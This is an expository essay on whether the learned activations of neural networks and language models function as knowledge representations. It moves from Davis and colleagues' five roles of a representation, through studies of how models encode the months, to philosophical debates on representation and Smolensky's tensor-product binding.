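# Neural networks' internal representations as knowledge representations with structural assumptions

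## What is a knowledge representation, and what goes on inside a neural network?

Knowledge representation is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) that studies how to store information about the world in a form a machine can reason with. From the late 1950s into the 1980s, researchers mostly wrote this information by hand, using formal logic, if-then rules, or "frames", which describe typical objects and situations with slots for the details. A medical diagnosis program, for example, contained what its authors had typed in about diseases and symptoms, and anyone who knew the notation could read it.

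Neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, learn information through training rather than having people enter it as facts. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does its task well. Whatever the network has learned about months, cities or grammar is somewhere in those numbers and in the further numbers it computes from each input. The hand-written formats carried assumptions about what the world contains and what follows from what. To ask properly whether the learned patterns carry the same kind of assumptions, one needs to know what a representation format does and what a network computes.

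### Five roles

Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993) observed in *What is a Knowledge Representation?* that their field had produced many formats but few direct answers to that question. They answered that a knowledge representation plays five roles at once.

A knowledge representation is first a surrogate. A program that plans the assembly of a bicycle contains no wheels or chains, so it works on stand-ins for them. The semantics of the representation specify what each stand-in stands for. Stand-ins can be more or less faithful, but never perfectly so, because the only completely accurate representation of an object is the object itself. Davis and colleagues conclude that any system that reasons long enough and broadly enough about the natural world will make mistakes, however sound its logic.

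If every stand-in leaves something out, choosing a representation also means choosing what to leave out. Davis and colleagues call this second role ontological commitment, a choice of the terms in which to see the world. An engineer may describe a circuit as components joined by connections along which signals pass instantly, or may treat a resistor as an extended medium through which a wave travels at finite speed. Both descriptions are useful, but the first has no way to represent delay along a wire.

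Their best-known contrast is between two programs for medical diagnosis, MYCIN and INTERNIST. The designers of MYCIN used rules, so they described medicine as a body of empirical associations that lead from symptom to disease, and extending the program means adding another association. The designers of INTERNIST used frames, so they described medicine as a set of prototypical diseases, "classic cases" to match against the patient, and extending that program means describing another disease.

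Commitments of this sort accumulate in layers. Choosing frames favours prototypes, defaults and a hierarchy of kinds, but leaves open what the prototypes represent. INTERNIST's designers chose diseases and sorted them by organ system, with "liver disease" and "kidney disease" near the top. They still had to decide which conditions to count as diseases, and Davis and colleagues mention alcoholism and chronic fatigue syndrome as cases where that decision is medically contested.

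They also separate a representation from a data structure. A semantic net is a set of concepts joined by labelled links, and a programmer will nearly always store it as a graph, with nodes and edges in memory. A graph can contain loops, but a net that describes family relations cannot have one in its "parent" links, because nobody is their own ancestor. The net is a representation because it corresponds to something in the world, and that correspondence constrains it. A list of numbers inside a neural network is likewise only a data structure until something establishes such a correspondence, and philosophers disagree about what can do so.

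The third role of a representation is to serve as a partial theory of reasoning. Davis and colleagues distinguish the inferences a representation sanctions, or permits, from those it recommends. For example, logic permits one to infer "A and A" from a statement A, then "A and A and A", and so on forever. These inferences are all valid, but none is worth drawing. Traditional logic permits only sound inferences and, by design, does not recommend which of them to draw. Frames permit much riskier inferences. For example, a system that has matched a scene to its birthday-party frame may assume there is a cake until it learns otherwise.

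Two logically equivalent sentences can suggest different inferences. "If X1, X2 and X3, then X4" is equivalent to "not X1, or not X2, or X4, or not X3", but the if-then version presents X1, X2 and X3 as conditions to establish in order to conclude X4. Programming languages such as Prolog use that grouping to guide deduction, and the second version lacks it. Davis and colleagues use the example to show what a notation can lose when it doesn't indicate which inferences to draw. They answer critics who dismissed frames as merely new notation for logic with a different argument, that a format's ontological commitments and computational properties are also part of what makes it the representation it is.

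The remaining roles are practical. A representation is a medium for efficient computation. A rule-based system, for example, keeps an index from goals to the rules that could establish them, so it doesn't have to search through everything. A representation is also a medium of human expression, the language in which people tell the machine about the world. In a footnote, Davis and colleagues consider machines that invent their own representations from experience. They write that if people could not understand those representations, the machines would be unable to tell us what they know or explain their conclusions.

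In *Lecture 25* of a later MIT course, Szolovits said that modern machine-learning models deserve their reputation for being hard to understand, and gave GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, as an example. The 1993 article had already listed five traditions with different conceptions of intelligent reasoning, rooted in mathematical logic, psychology, biology, statistics and economics. The biological tradition includes connectionism, the research programme from which today's neural networks descend, which treats reasoning as behaviour that emerges when a great many very simple processors work in parallel. The article discusses logic and psychology at length but gives connectionism only a few lines, leaving open what its ontological commitments might be.

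That question is easier to test using the narrower notion of a structural assumption. This is a restriction on which things a representation can distinguish, which relations it encodes easily, or which inferences it makes by default. The instant-signal circuit model represents long and short wires identically. INTERNIST's hierarchy encodes "is a kind of liver disease" easily but is less suited to an illness that attacks several organs. The assumed cake is a default inference. The definition doesn't require anyone to have intended the restriction, so it can apply to a format that no one designed.

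*Toward principles for the design of ontologies* uses a different definition from that of Davis and colleagues, attributing an ontological commitment to an agent when its observable actions are consistent with the definitions in an ontology, whatever symbols it uses internally. This definition would let one determine a network's commitments from its outputs alone. The definition of Davis and colleagues requires looking inside the network, because MYCIN and INTERNIST might have given a patient the same diagnosis despite their different commitments.

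### What a network computes

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer does simple arithmetic on a list of numbers. In the plainest kind, a layer takes an input list x and computes

h = f(Wx + b)

where W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and f is a simple function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. The result h is the layer's activation vector: the list of numbers that the layer produces for a given input. It becomes the input of the next layer. The weights stay fixed once training is over, while the activation vectors change with every input. Researchers describe such systems as sub-symbolic, because they work on numerical patterns whose single elements need not stand for anything nameable.

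The basic operation in Wx is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results, so (1, 2) · (3, −1) = 3 − 2 = 1. It equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It is large when the vectors point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. Each row of W therefore acts as a template, and the layer measures how well the input matches each one.

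A list of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, so researchers can describe networks geometrically. A direction is a fixed line in that space along which a network may encode a concept's presence or strength. The dot product of an activation vector with a vector of length one along the line gives the activation's amount in that direction. *Beyond Components* (2025) describes directions in language models that push the output towards "he" or "she", with a strength that depends on the context. The experimenters could reliably change the model's choice of pronoun by altering one number, the amount along such a direction.

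Researchers can't plot thousands of dimensions directly, so they often reduce them with principal component analysis. They collect the activation vectors for many inputs, subtract the average, and find the direction along which the vectors spread out most. Each later component is the direction with the most remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Researchers can then plot two or three components. The method ranks directions by spread, but a direction with little spread may still strongly affect what the network does.

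A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The network produces an output, and a formula called the loss scores how wrong it is. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. Training moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with new examples a vast number of times. For a language model, the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If a training text continues "The month after June is" with "July", the weights shift to give "July" a higher probability. The loss scores only the prediction, so it doesn't specify how the network should store the order of the months.

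Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and then keeps a running vector for every position in the text, the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector twice. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the updates at position i are:

h_i ← h_i + Attention(h_1, …, h_i)

h_i ← h_i + MLP(h_i)

Attention moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from each running vector. For each position, it takes the dot products of the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts these scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds the values, weighted by those proportions, to the running vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small, plain network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector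 for every token in its vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Every component adds to the same running vector, the residual stream, so later layers can use what earlier ones added. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the stream to an addressable memory, because components can use different subspaces of it, much as a program uses different memory locations. The comparison suggests something like a store of variables but does not identify them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes neurons and attention heads, which are countable parts of the architecture, from a "feature", which is a hypothesis about a variable that the model uses.

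Researchers test such hypotheses in two main ways. One is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a concept from activation vectors. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the vectors. The other is an intervention, in which researchers change activation vectors to see how the output changes. This gives evidence about whether the network uses the information.

### The twelve months in three formats

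Take a small piece of knowledge, the order of the months, and a typical question about it: which month comes six months after August?

A lookup table has one row per question, so covering every starting month and every step from one to twelve takes 12 × 12 = 144 rows. The row for "August, six" contains "February". Any stored question can be answered with a single lookup. But the rows are independent, so if somebody enters "March" by mistake, no other row conflicts with it, and the table is no help with a step of thirteen. The table could hold any pattern of answers, including nonsense, so it assumes little more than that there are twelve different labels.

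The vector counterpart of such bare labels is the one-hot code, where January is (1, 0, 0, …), February is (0, 1, 0, …), and so on. The dot product of any two different months is zero, so January is no more similar to February than to July. In *Deep Learning*, Suchanek says this is the drawback of one-hot codes for words in general, since similar words do not get similar vectors.

A net of "next month" links needs twelve nodes and twelve links. To find the month six months after August, one follows six links, through September, October, November, December and January to February. Finding the month thirteen months ahead works the same way but takes more steps, and following a link backwards gives the preceding month. The calendar constrains this net as kinship constrains the family net. Its links must form a single ring through all twelve nodes, whereas a graph in general could contain two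 separate rings of six.

Mistakes also differ in that they occur together, because all the answers come from the same few links. If the link from December wrongly leads to March, every route that crosses it ends in the wrong place, so 78 of the 144 answers are wrong.

The circle places month number m (January = 1) at the point

(cos 30m°, sin 30m°)

so that each month lies 30 degrees beyond the one before. "k months later" becomes a rotation by 30k degrees, and any k takes a single operation. August sits at 240 degrees, at about (−0.50, −0.87). Six months is half a turn, which reverses both signs and gives (0.50, 0.87), at 60 degrees: February. Closeness comes free as well. The dot product of two months is the cosine of the angle between them, 0.87 for neighbours, 0 for months three apart and −1 for opposite ones.

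The circle builds in stronger assumptions than one-hot codes do. It puts three months after December and fifteen months after December at the same point, so the year is lost. It also makes some groups of months much easier to pick out than others. For example, the months whose dot product with the January direction exceeds 0.6 are December, January and February, the northern winter. Any test of this form selects an unbroken run of months, so no single direction in the plane of the circle can pick out the months with 31 days. With one-hot codes, that group is as easy to pick out as winter, because the sum of its seven months' vectors can serve as the direction. A learner that sees a few examples of a rule about months will therefore tend to extend it to neighbouring months if it works from the circle, but has no reason to do so if it works from one-hot codes.

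*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found the circle in real language models. GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B all arrange the months around it in calendar order. Of the 144 questions, Llama answered 143 correctly and Mistral 125. GPT-2 answered 10, about as many as the 12 expected from guessing among twelve months. GPT-2 thus fails to solve the problem even though it has a format in which the problem is a simple rotation.

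Even a model that answers correctly may not rotate anything. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, which also holds the months on a circle at the position of the month's name. At the final position, where the model combines "six" with "August", they found no circle at the layer that does the combining. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, and only then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation vector from a months question into a plain addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases (counting those where it came out 100 too high) and never gave a month. In the vocabulary of 1993, the circle makes it easy to reason by rotation, but Llama reasons by addition, which the layout of the stored months was not enough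 to show.

### Where structure can come from

Suppose someone plots a network's activation vectors for the months and sees a ring. The ring could have come from the network's design, its training data, the particular solution reached in training, or the tool that drew the plot.

A network's design affects what it learns, even when nobody intended it to. In *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Bau (2024) retells a story about the young Jerry Sussman, who was training a neural network to play noughts and crosses. Sussman told Marvin Minsky that he had wired the network at random so that it would have no preconceptions. Minsky shut his eyes and explained that he was doing so to make the room empty. A randomly wired network still has preconceptions, but the programmer doesn't know what they are. Bau pairs the story with David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem, according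 to which all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A method that does well on language must therefore have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. In a transformer, the obvious places to look for this bias are the sums and dot products its designers built it from.

Data alone can shape a network's representations. For example, a text that mentions December is more likely to mention January than July, and such regularities may be enough to make the network arrange its representations of the months in a ring.

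But design and data do not fully determine what a network learns. Small networks that learn addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2, also arrange the numbers in circles. Engels and colleagues recount that earlier researchers found two different procedures that use those circles, the "clock" and the "pizza". Llama's detour through 14 is also learned, and a designer would be unlikely to choose it for the calendar.

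The structure that the analyst adds is the easiest to overlook, because it looks like a finding. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, re-examined the ring that language models form for the days of the week. The measurements are seven average activation vectors, one per day, and a fitting procedure adds the smooth curve through them. Engels and colleagues had seen phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift a vector slightly towards the next day, which suggested that the curve was real and represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but found that phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When they moved a day's vector along the curve, up to halfway to its neighbour, the model's predicted hour for an event changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction off the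 ring changed it by one to two hours.

They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Their other main evidence is that pushes have little effect on later layers near each day but a large effect between days. They are less sure of this evidence, since nobody yet knows how reliably regions where pushes have little effect mark the states a network uses. Days are also discrete, so a quantity that varies smoothly, such as colour, might behave differently. If the months work as the days do, the network would represent only the twelve points, and the line between them would be a guess until someone shows that a vector at 45 degrees, halfway between January at 30 and February at 60, has an effect that the vectors for those two months do not.

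## When does a pattern of activity represent something?

A pattern can correlate with something without standing in for it. The ring of months in a language model looks like a calendar when plotted, but the model may not use it as one. Machine-learning researchers often overlook this difference. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that some call any intermediate activation pattern a "representation", whether or not it has a clear role in encoding content. The surrogate role that Davis and colleagues described is more demanding, because the system must reason with the surrogate in place of the thing itself.

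### Ramsey's job description

The philosopher William Ramsey thinks cognitive scientists have been just as careless with the word. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he compares their habit to an episode in astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, solid spheres explained why the stars kept their relative positions as they circled the Earth. Copernicus proposed that the Earth turns instead, so nothing had to hold the stars in place, but he kept the spheres. Ramsey argues that representations helped explain thinking in theories that treat it as the manipulation of symbols. Researchers then carried the concept over into theories based on neural networks, where it often means little more than an "inner" or "causally relevant" state.

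He challenges anyone who posits representations to give a job description for them, which means specifying what a state does that makes it a representation and not merely a cause. Biologists who posit genes specify what genes do, and can then look for the molecules that do it. A theorist could call viruses "representations" and still have a good theory of disease, but the name would add nothing to the explanation.

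Representations ordinarily inform somebody, which makes it hard to describe what they do inside a brain or a neural network. Driftwood that happens to trace the route to a nearby lake becomes a map only when a person uses it as one. A brain or network has no person inside it to read its representations, so a theory has to describe in mechanical terms how the system uses them.

Ramsey thinks that many theories fail to show that a state serves as a representation because they rely on what he calls the receptor notion. On this notion, as Akagi explains in *Representation Re-construed*, a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. By that standard, a mechanism in a Venus flytrap represents prey. According to Sprevak's review of Ramsey's book, Ramsey proposes calling such states causal relays or dispositions instead and continuing the science much as before. Ramsey does accept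 inner states that represent as maps do, by having a structure similar to that of what they represent, but he finds them mainly in the older, symbolic theories.

### Too many pictures to memorise

The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack thinks neural networks can meet the challenge. In *The physics of representation* (*Synthese*, 2020), he argues that any system that behaves intelligently must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world. Without them, it would have to memorise what to do in every situation, and there are too many.

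A grey pixel can take 256 values, so two pixels have 256² = 65,536 combinations and n pixels have 256ⁿ. Poldrack's example, a photograph of his cat in a hat, has about 1.5 million pixels. There are far more possible images of that size than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. A lookup table for the months needed only 144 rows, but one for these images would be impossibly large. Yet networks with tens of millions of parameters recognise cats in photographs they have never processed.

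Poldrack attributes their success to a match between the networks and the world. Physical laws allow only a tiny share of possible images to occur, and most of the rest would look like noise. Image-recognition networks have inductive biases that suit the images that do occur. For example, they combine neighbouring pixels first and build larger patterns out of smaller ones.

The counting argument rules out pure memorisation and shows that a successful learner makes assumptions that fit the world. Those assumptions need not involve surrogates, meaning internal states that stand for the things the assumptions concern. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image, so it treats a cat much the same if the cat moves three pixels down. The assumption that position makes little difference to an object's identity is built into the network's wiring,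 but none of its activations stands for that fact.

Poldrack also accepts that something can reliably cause a pattern of activity without the pattern representing it. His example is the beta cell of the pancreas, which responds to blood sugar with electrical activity strikingly like a neuron's. Few philosophers would accept that the cell represents blood sugar in the way that brains represent the contents of thought. Poldrack argues that visual cortex and image networks do more than beta cells because their layers mirror how the visible world is built up from parts.

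One proposed test is whether a representation can do its job when the thing it represents is absent, which philosophers call decoupling. Experimenters used light to activate chosen neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, and the mouse behaved as if it had seen something that was not there. This is good evidence that the neurons' activity causes the behaviour. But an artificially stimulated beta cell would also release insulin without a rise in blood sugar, so decoupling of this kind doesn't distinguish representations from receptors.

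The other consideration is error, as when a change that people can't see leads a network to classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon. Such cases raise what philosophers call the disjunction problem. The network's "gibbon" state may mean "a gibbon, or a doctored picture that has the same effect", in which case the network has made no mistake. Poldrack replies that we know the network was trained to minimise classification errors, and by that standard "gibbon" is wrong.

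This is a good answer for the network's output, since the training images come with correct labels, but it is less helpful for the unlabeled states in between. A language model's success at predicting the next token doesn't show whether an internal state stands for the month, the season or just a set of likely next words.

### Information, use and error

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria that apply directly to these intermediate states. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), she argues that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Her hypothetical examples show what each criterion requires.

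Suppose a language model has to continue "The man with the children" with "is" or "are". The right choice depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. Write Z for that property and h for the activation vector. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty left once one knows h. If half of the sentences have singular subjects, H(Z) is one bit, and a vector that settles the matter carries that whole bit. Harding's test is whether a probe can predict the subject's number from the activation vectors of sentences it was not trained on.

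Activation vectors pass this test easily. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that the vectors a language model computes for words in context contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does, under the mild assumption that the sentence can be recovered from the vectors. Computing the vectors cannot add information about the property, and none is lost if the sentence can be recovered. But a sentence printed on a page also carries this information, even though the page does not use it.

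Use is harder to establish. Say the model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. A researcher alters the vector so that probes become less certain whether the subject is singular. If a is the alteration, then every successful probe g that might plausibly resemble the model's own way of reading the vector should satisfy

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

while probes for other properties should give nearly the same predictions as before. If the model was using the information about number, its probabilities should move towards 50 per cent each. A shift to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were" might also make the model's performance worse, but it would be no evidence about number, because the model would still be choosing the singular. And if the alteration had also scrambled the vector's information about which words depend on which, even the expected result would be hard to interpret.

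To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, an early transformer, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher could test this by changing the vector so that probes classify the word as a noun, without changing anything else. If the explanation is right, BERT should then give a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical. A vector can be wrong about "waltzes" only if BERT's vectors track word classes in general, which distinguishes misrepresentation from having no representation of word classes at all.

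*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls this last criterion redundant for its own purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation doesn't need the criterion, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. The paper also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting explanations less general.

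The criterion for surrogates is worth keeping, though, because a surrogate can be wrong, and a system that reasons with a faulty one will reach faulty conclusions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that carrying information, in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense, is factive: a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. A state that only carried information in this sense could therefore never be wrong.

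Even together, the criteria don't exclude the beta cell. It carries information about blood sugar, and the body uses that information. A drug can make it behave as though blood sugar were high, and correcting its state would then improve the body's control of blood sugar. Harding offers the criteria as important building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. She also allows that when two properties go together in the training data and no intervention can separate them, there may be no fact of the matter about which one the pattern represents.

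### When relations between vectors matter

The maps that Ramsey accepts suggest another criterion, a usable match in structure. The distances between dots on a map mirror the distances between towns, so a traveller can compare two routes without walking them. Philosophers call an inner state that works this way a structural representation. As Artiga (2024) notes, the concept is meant to pick out processes that are hard to explain without appealing to representations.

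The mirroring has an exact definition. Let f assign a thing in the world to each vector. Then f preserves structure if, for a relation R between vectors and a relation R′ between things,

R(x₁, x₂) if and only if R′(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

On the circle of months, R could be "30 degrees apart" and R′ "next to each other in the calendar". A mapping like this is a homomorphism, which can assign the same month to several vectors. A model computes a slightly different vector for August in every sentence, so an isomorphism, which allows only one vector per month, is a poor fit for networks. Mallory used to define structural representation by a form of isomorphism, but in *Formats of representation in large language models* agrees with fellow philosopher Corey Maley that homomorphism is better.

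Mirroring alone is still too weak a condition for representation. A beta cell's activity rises with blood sugar, so its levels of activity come in the same order as the levels of sugar. Mallory calls such a system analogue. The matching order can be useful because a small disturbance in the state produces only a small error in what it represents. But Mallory holds that a relation between vectors represents a relation between things only if some operation uses it. If insulin release depends only on the cell's present activity, no operation compares one level with another, so the order of the levels doesn't represent anything.

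A transformer's attention contains an operation of the right sort, the dot product of a query and a key that sets how much position i takes from position j:

score(i, j) = (W_Q h_i) · (W_K h_j)

where W_Q and W_K are the learned weights that produce the query and the key. The result depends on how two activation vectors lie in relation to each other. Suppose, as an illustration, that W_Q rotates the circle of months forward by 30 degrees and W_K leaves it alone. The query from "August", at 240 degrees, then points to 270 degrees. Its score with "September" is 1, with "October" 0.87, with "July" 0.5 and with "March" −1. This component would find the next month wherever it appeared earlier in the text, and it would do so by means of the angle between the vectors.

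Mallory contrasts this with recurrent networks, which read a text step by step and compress it into a single vector. They have no operation that computes the relation between two word vectors, so he thinks attention gives transformers greater expressive power. The difference may be more in how easily a network can compute the relation than in whether it can, since ordinary layers can learn to approximate a product of two inputs. The dot product also makes it possible to use the circle but doesn't guarantee it, because training might produce weights that discard the circle and compare the words in some other respect.

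Comparing angles is a fairly simple ability. In *What do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) argues that transformers support at best "linear" formats for processing, while human language depends on richer ones. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, Klein holds that language models can represent complex causal or linguistic structures even though their internal formats are remarkably simple.

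### Duede's two senses of "representation"

Eamon Duede, another philosopher, suspects that much of the evidence for rich representations in networks rests on an ambiguity in the word "representation". *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) distinguishes a functional sense from a relational one. In the functional sense, a representation is a mechanism that affects behaviour or helps to achieve a goal, and networks obviously have those. In the relational sense, a model represents a target when its features resemble or correspond to the target's. To avoid confusing the two, Duede calls a network's internal states "learned transformations".

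Duede gives an example from materials science. Researchers trained a network to predict the formation enthalpy of materials, the heat absorbed or released when they form. They reported that its first layer grouped chemical elements by their place in the periodic table and that later layers reflected interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of the domain. Duede objects that this conclusion assumes the early layers contain chemical concepts for the later ones to combine. We can be certain only that each layer is a mathematical function of the one before.

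He also does not accept that the spread of information across a network supports the richer reading. If every unit contributes to everything the network computes, retraining the network, even with the same settings, changes every unit's contribution, so he sees no reason to expect a single unit to have a fixed meaning.

Duede accepts that a network as a whole represents its target, because its inputs and outputs stand for definite quantities, such as a person's height in centimetres. But he thinks scientists are justified only in treating it as a highly idealised model. He compares it to the lattice gas, a grid with simple update rules that reproduces the large-scale flow of fluids. Anyone who took the grid as a literal description of water would be misled. Similarly, a scientist who infers a mechanism of nature from a network's inner layers needs independent evidence that the network encodes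 it.

Duede's argument is a serious warning for anyone who hopes to learn chemistry from a network's layers, but it doesn't rule out surrogates. He asks whether most of a network's units and weights have an interpretation, whereas a surrogate could be a single direction among thousands. His point about retraining also concerns units, and an arrangement of vectors can survive when the units change. GPT-2, Mistral and Llama all place the months in a circle even though their units differ. But this agreement doesn't settle what the circle represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that alignment between models does not by itself justify conclusions about what they represent.

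Duede's distinction also shows why correlations or interventions alone may not be enough, since a probe may find a correspondence that the network never uses, and an intervention may reveal a cause that doesn't correspond to anything in particular. The philosopher Shea combines the two senses. He argues that many explanations in cognitive science rely on internal entities that stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in processes that serve a task. Mallory's condition applies the same idea to the relations between vectors.

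### What the months would have to show

For Llama's month vectors to count as surrogates, they should encode the month even when the text doesn't name it, as in a question about the month of Halloween. Otherwise they may reflect only the month's name. Replacing August's vector with September's should change the answer to "six months later" from February to March without changing the reply's grammar. Some of the model's mistakes should also come from a vector for the wrong month, and substituting the right one should correct them.

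A network that stored twelve unrelated labels and looked up every answer could pass all of these tests. Its labels would stand in for the months, but their arrangement would not affect its answers. To show that the circle matters, researchers would have to find an operation whose result depends on the angle between month vectors and show that the model's answers depend on that operation. When Feucht and colleagues examined the step at which Llama combines "six" with "August", they found ordinary addition. So the model may well be reasoning with a surrogate for August at that step, but without using the circle as a surrogate for the calendar.

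## Can vectors hold relations and propositions?

A vector that stands for August corresponds to a single word. Most reasoning needs whole statements, such as "Mary sees John", whose meaning depends on who does what as well as who is involved. Logic marks these roles by the order of the symbols, so a rule can treat See(mary, john) and See(john, mary) differently. A neural network has only lists of numbers, so it needs a numerical way to distinguish the person seeing from the person seen.

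### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks had no good way to represent relations and propositions. They compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". One is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The other writes expressions on a tape and follows the rule that whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears, it writes P. The expression "A&B" on the tape contains an "A", but the node doesn't, because only its label has parts, and changing the label wouldn't change how the network runs. The network would also need another connection to infer C from "C&D", whereas the tape machine's rule already covers every conjunction.

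Fodor and Pylyshyn call the tape machine "Classical". In a Classical system, complex representations have parts that are themselves representations, and the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. The system's processes also respond to that arrangement. Fodor and Pylyshyn insist that the physical counterparts of the symbols, and their structure, must cause the system's behaviour. A system doesn't qualify if an observer could describe it in structured expressions but something else causes its behaviour.

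Fodor and Pylyshyn's main evidence that minds are Classical is what they call systematicity. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might well know one sentence and not the other, since each entry is independent of the rest. If people instead build both sentences from the same parts by the same rule, anyone who can understand one can also understand the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn also think that people can in principle understand unboundedly many sentences, but they don't rely on this claim because their opponents deny it.

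Units dedicated to roles can represent one statement, but with two they can't show which agent goes with which patient. "John loves Mary" activates John-agent, loves and Mary-patient, but "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same six units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Units such as "agent of a loving of Mary" would separate the two, but the network would then need roughly as many units as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn recall the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

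This leaves connectionists with a dilemma, which Rowlands summarises in *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) before disputing it. If networks merely associate unstructured representations, they can't account for much of cognition. If they process complex representations, they only show how cognition is implemented. Fodor and Pylyshyn don't object to networks as implementations, but they think such networks may constrain theories of thought no more than quantum mechanics does.

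That second option matters more for knowledge representation than it did for their dispute about psychology. If a network trained only to predict text implemented a symbol system, it would have learned a format of objects, roles and relations that nobody gave it. Identifying the objects and roles it uses would reveal much about its ontological commitments.

### Smolensky's level below the symbol

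The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky rejected both sides of the dilemma. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes a "subsymbolic" level of explanation between symbols and neurons. What a traditional program represents with one symbol, a network represents with the activities of many units, which he calls subsymbols. A program can copy, compare or move a symbol, but subsymbols only take part in arithmetic. Higher-level rules and symbols still describe the network, but only approximately, because its behaviour comes from satisfying many soft numerical constraints at once. Smolensky wrote that it was "far from clear" whether such networks had enough computational power for high-level tasks.

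Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss the article in their own and answer that dividing concepts more finely doesn't provide structure. Suppose a network represents a cup with a set of features that includes "has a handle". That feature is part of the definition of a cup, much as "unmarried" is part of the definition of a bachelor. "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary" in a different sense, because the name has a position in the sentence and can take a different position in another sentence. Adding features to the set doesn't create such positions.

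### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky's answer to this was the tensor product. The problem it solves already appears with vectors of two numbers. Let Mary be (1, 0) and John be (0, 1), and leave the verb aside, since it is the same throughout. If a network represents a sentence by adding the vectors of the people in it, "Mary sees John" gives

(1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1)

and "John sees Mary" also gives (1, 1). The sum records who is involved but not who does what.

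Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, therefore gives a vector to each role as well as to each filler, meaning the thing that occupies the role. The tensor product of a filler f and a role r is a table of all the products of their entries:

(f ⊗ r)_ij = f_i r_j

The sum of these tables, one for each filler in its role, represents the whole structure. Let the agent role be (1, 0) and the patient role (0, 1). Mary as agent is the table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and John as patient is the table with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum, which represents "Mary sees John", has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table for "John sees Mary" has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the two sentences now have different representations.

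Multiplying the matrix by the agent vector, (1, 0), gives the vector for whoever is doing the seeing. Smolensky calls this operation unbinding. Each entry of the result is the dot product of one row of the matrix with (1, 0). The matrix for "Mary sees John" gives (1, 0), which is Mary, and the matrix for "John sees Mary" gives (0, 1), which is John.

It works so cleanly because the two roles are at right angles. Suppose the patient role is (0.6, 0.8) instead, which also has length one but has a dot product of 0.6 with the agent role. "Mary sees John" now has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying by the agent vector gives

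(1, 0.6) = Mary + 0.6 John.

The answer also contains some of the patient's filler. Smolensky proves that when the role vectors have length one, the wrong filler's share equals the cosine of the angle between those vectors.

A different vector, (1, −0.75), removes the leak. Its dot product with the agent role is 1 and with the patient role is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so multiplying the matrix by it gives exactly (1, 0). Such vectors exist whenever no role is a weighted sum of the others. However, because (1, −0.75) has length 1.25, it makes random noise in the matrix 25 per cent larger. With only two numbers per role, any third role, such as the instrument used, would also be a weighted sum of the first two.

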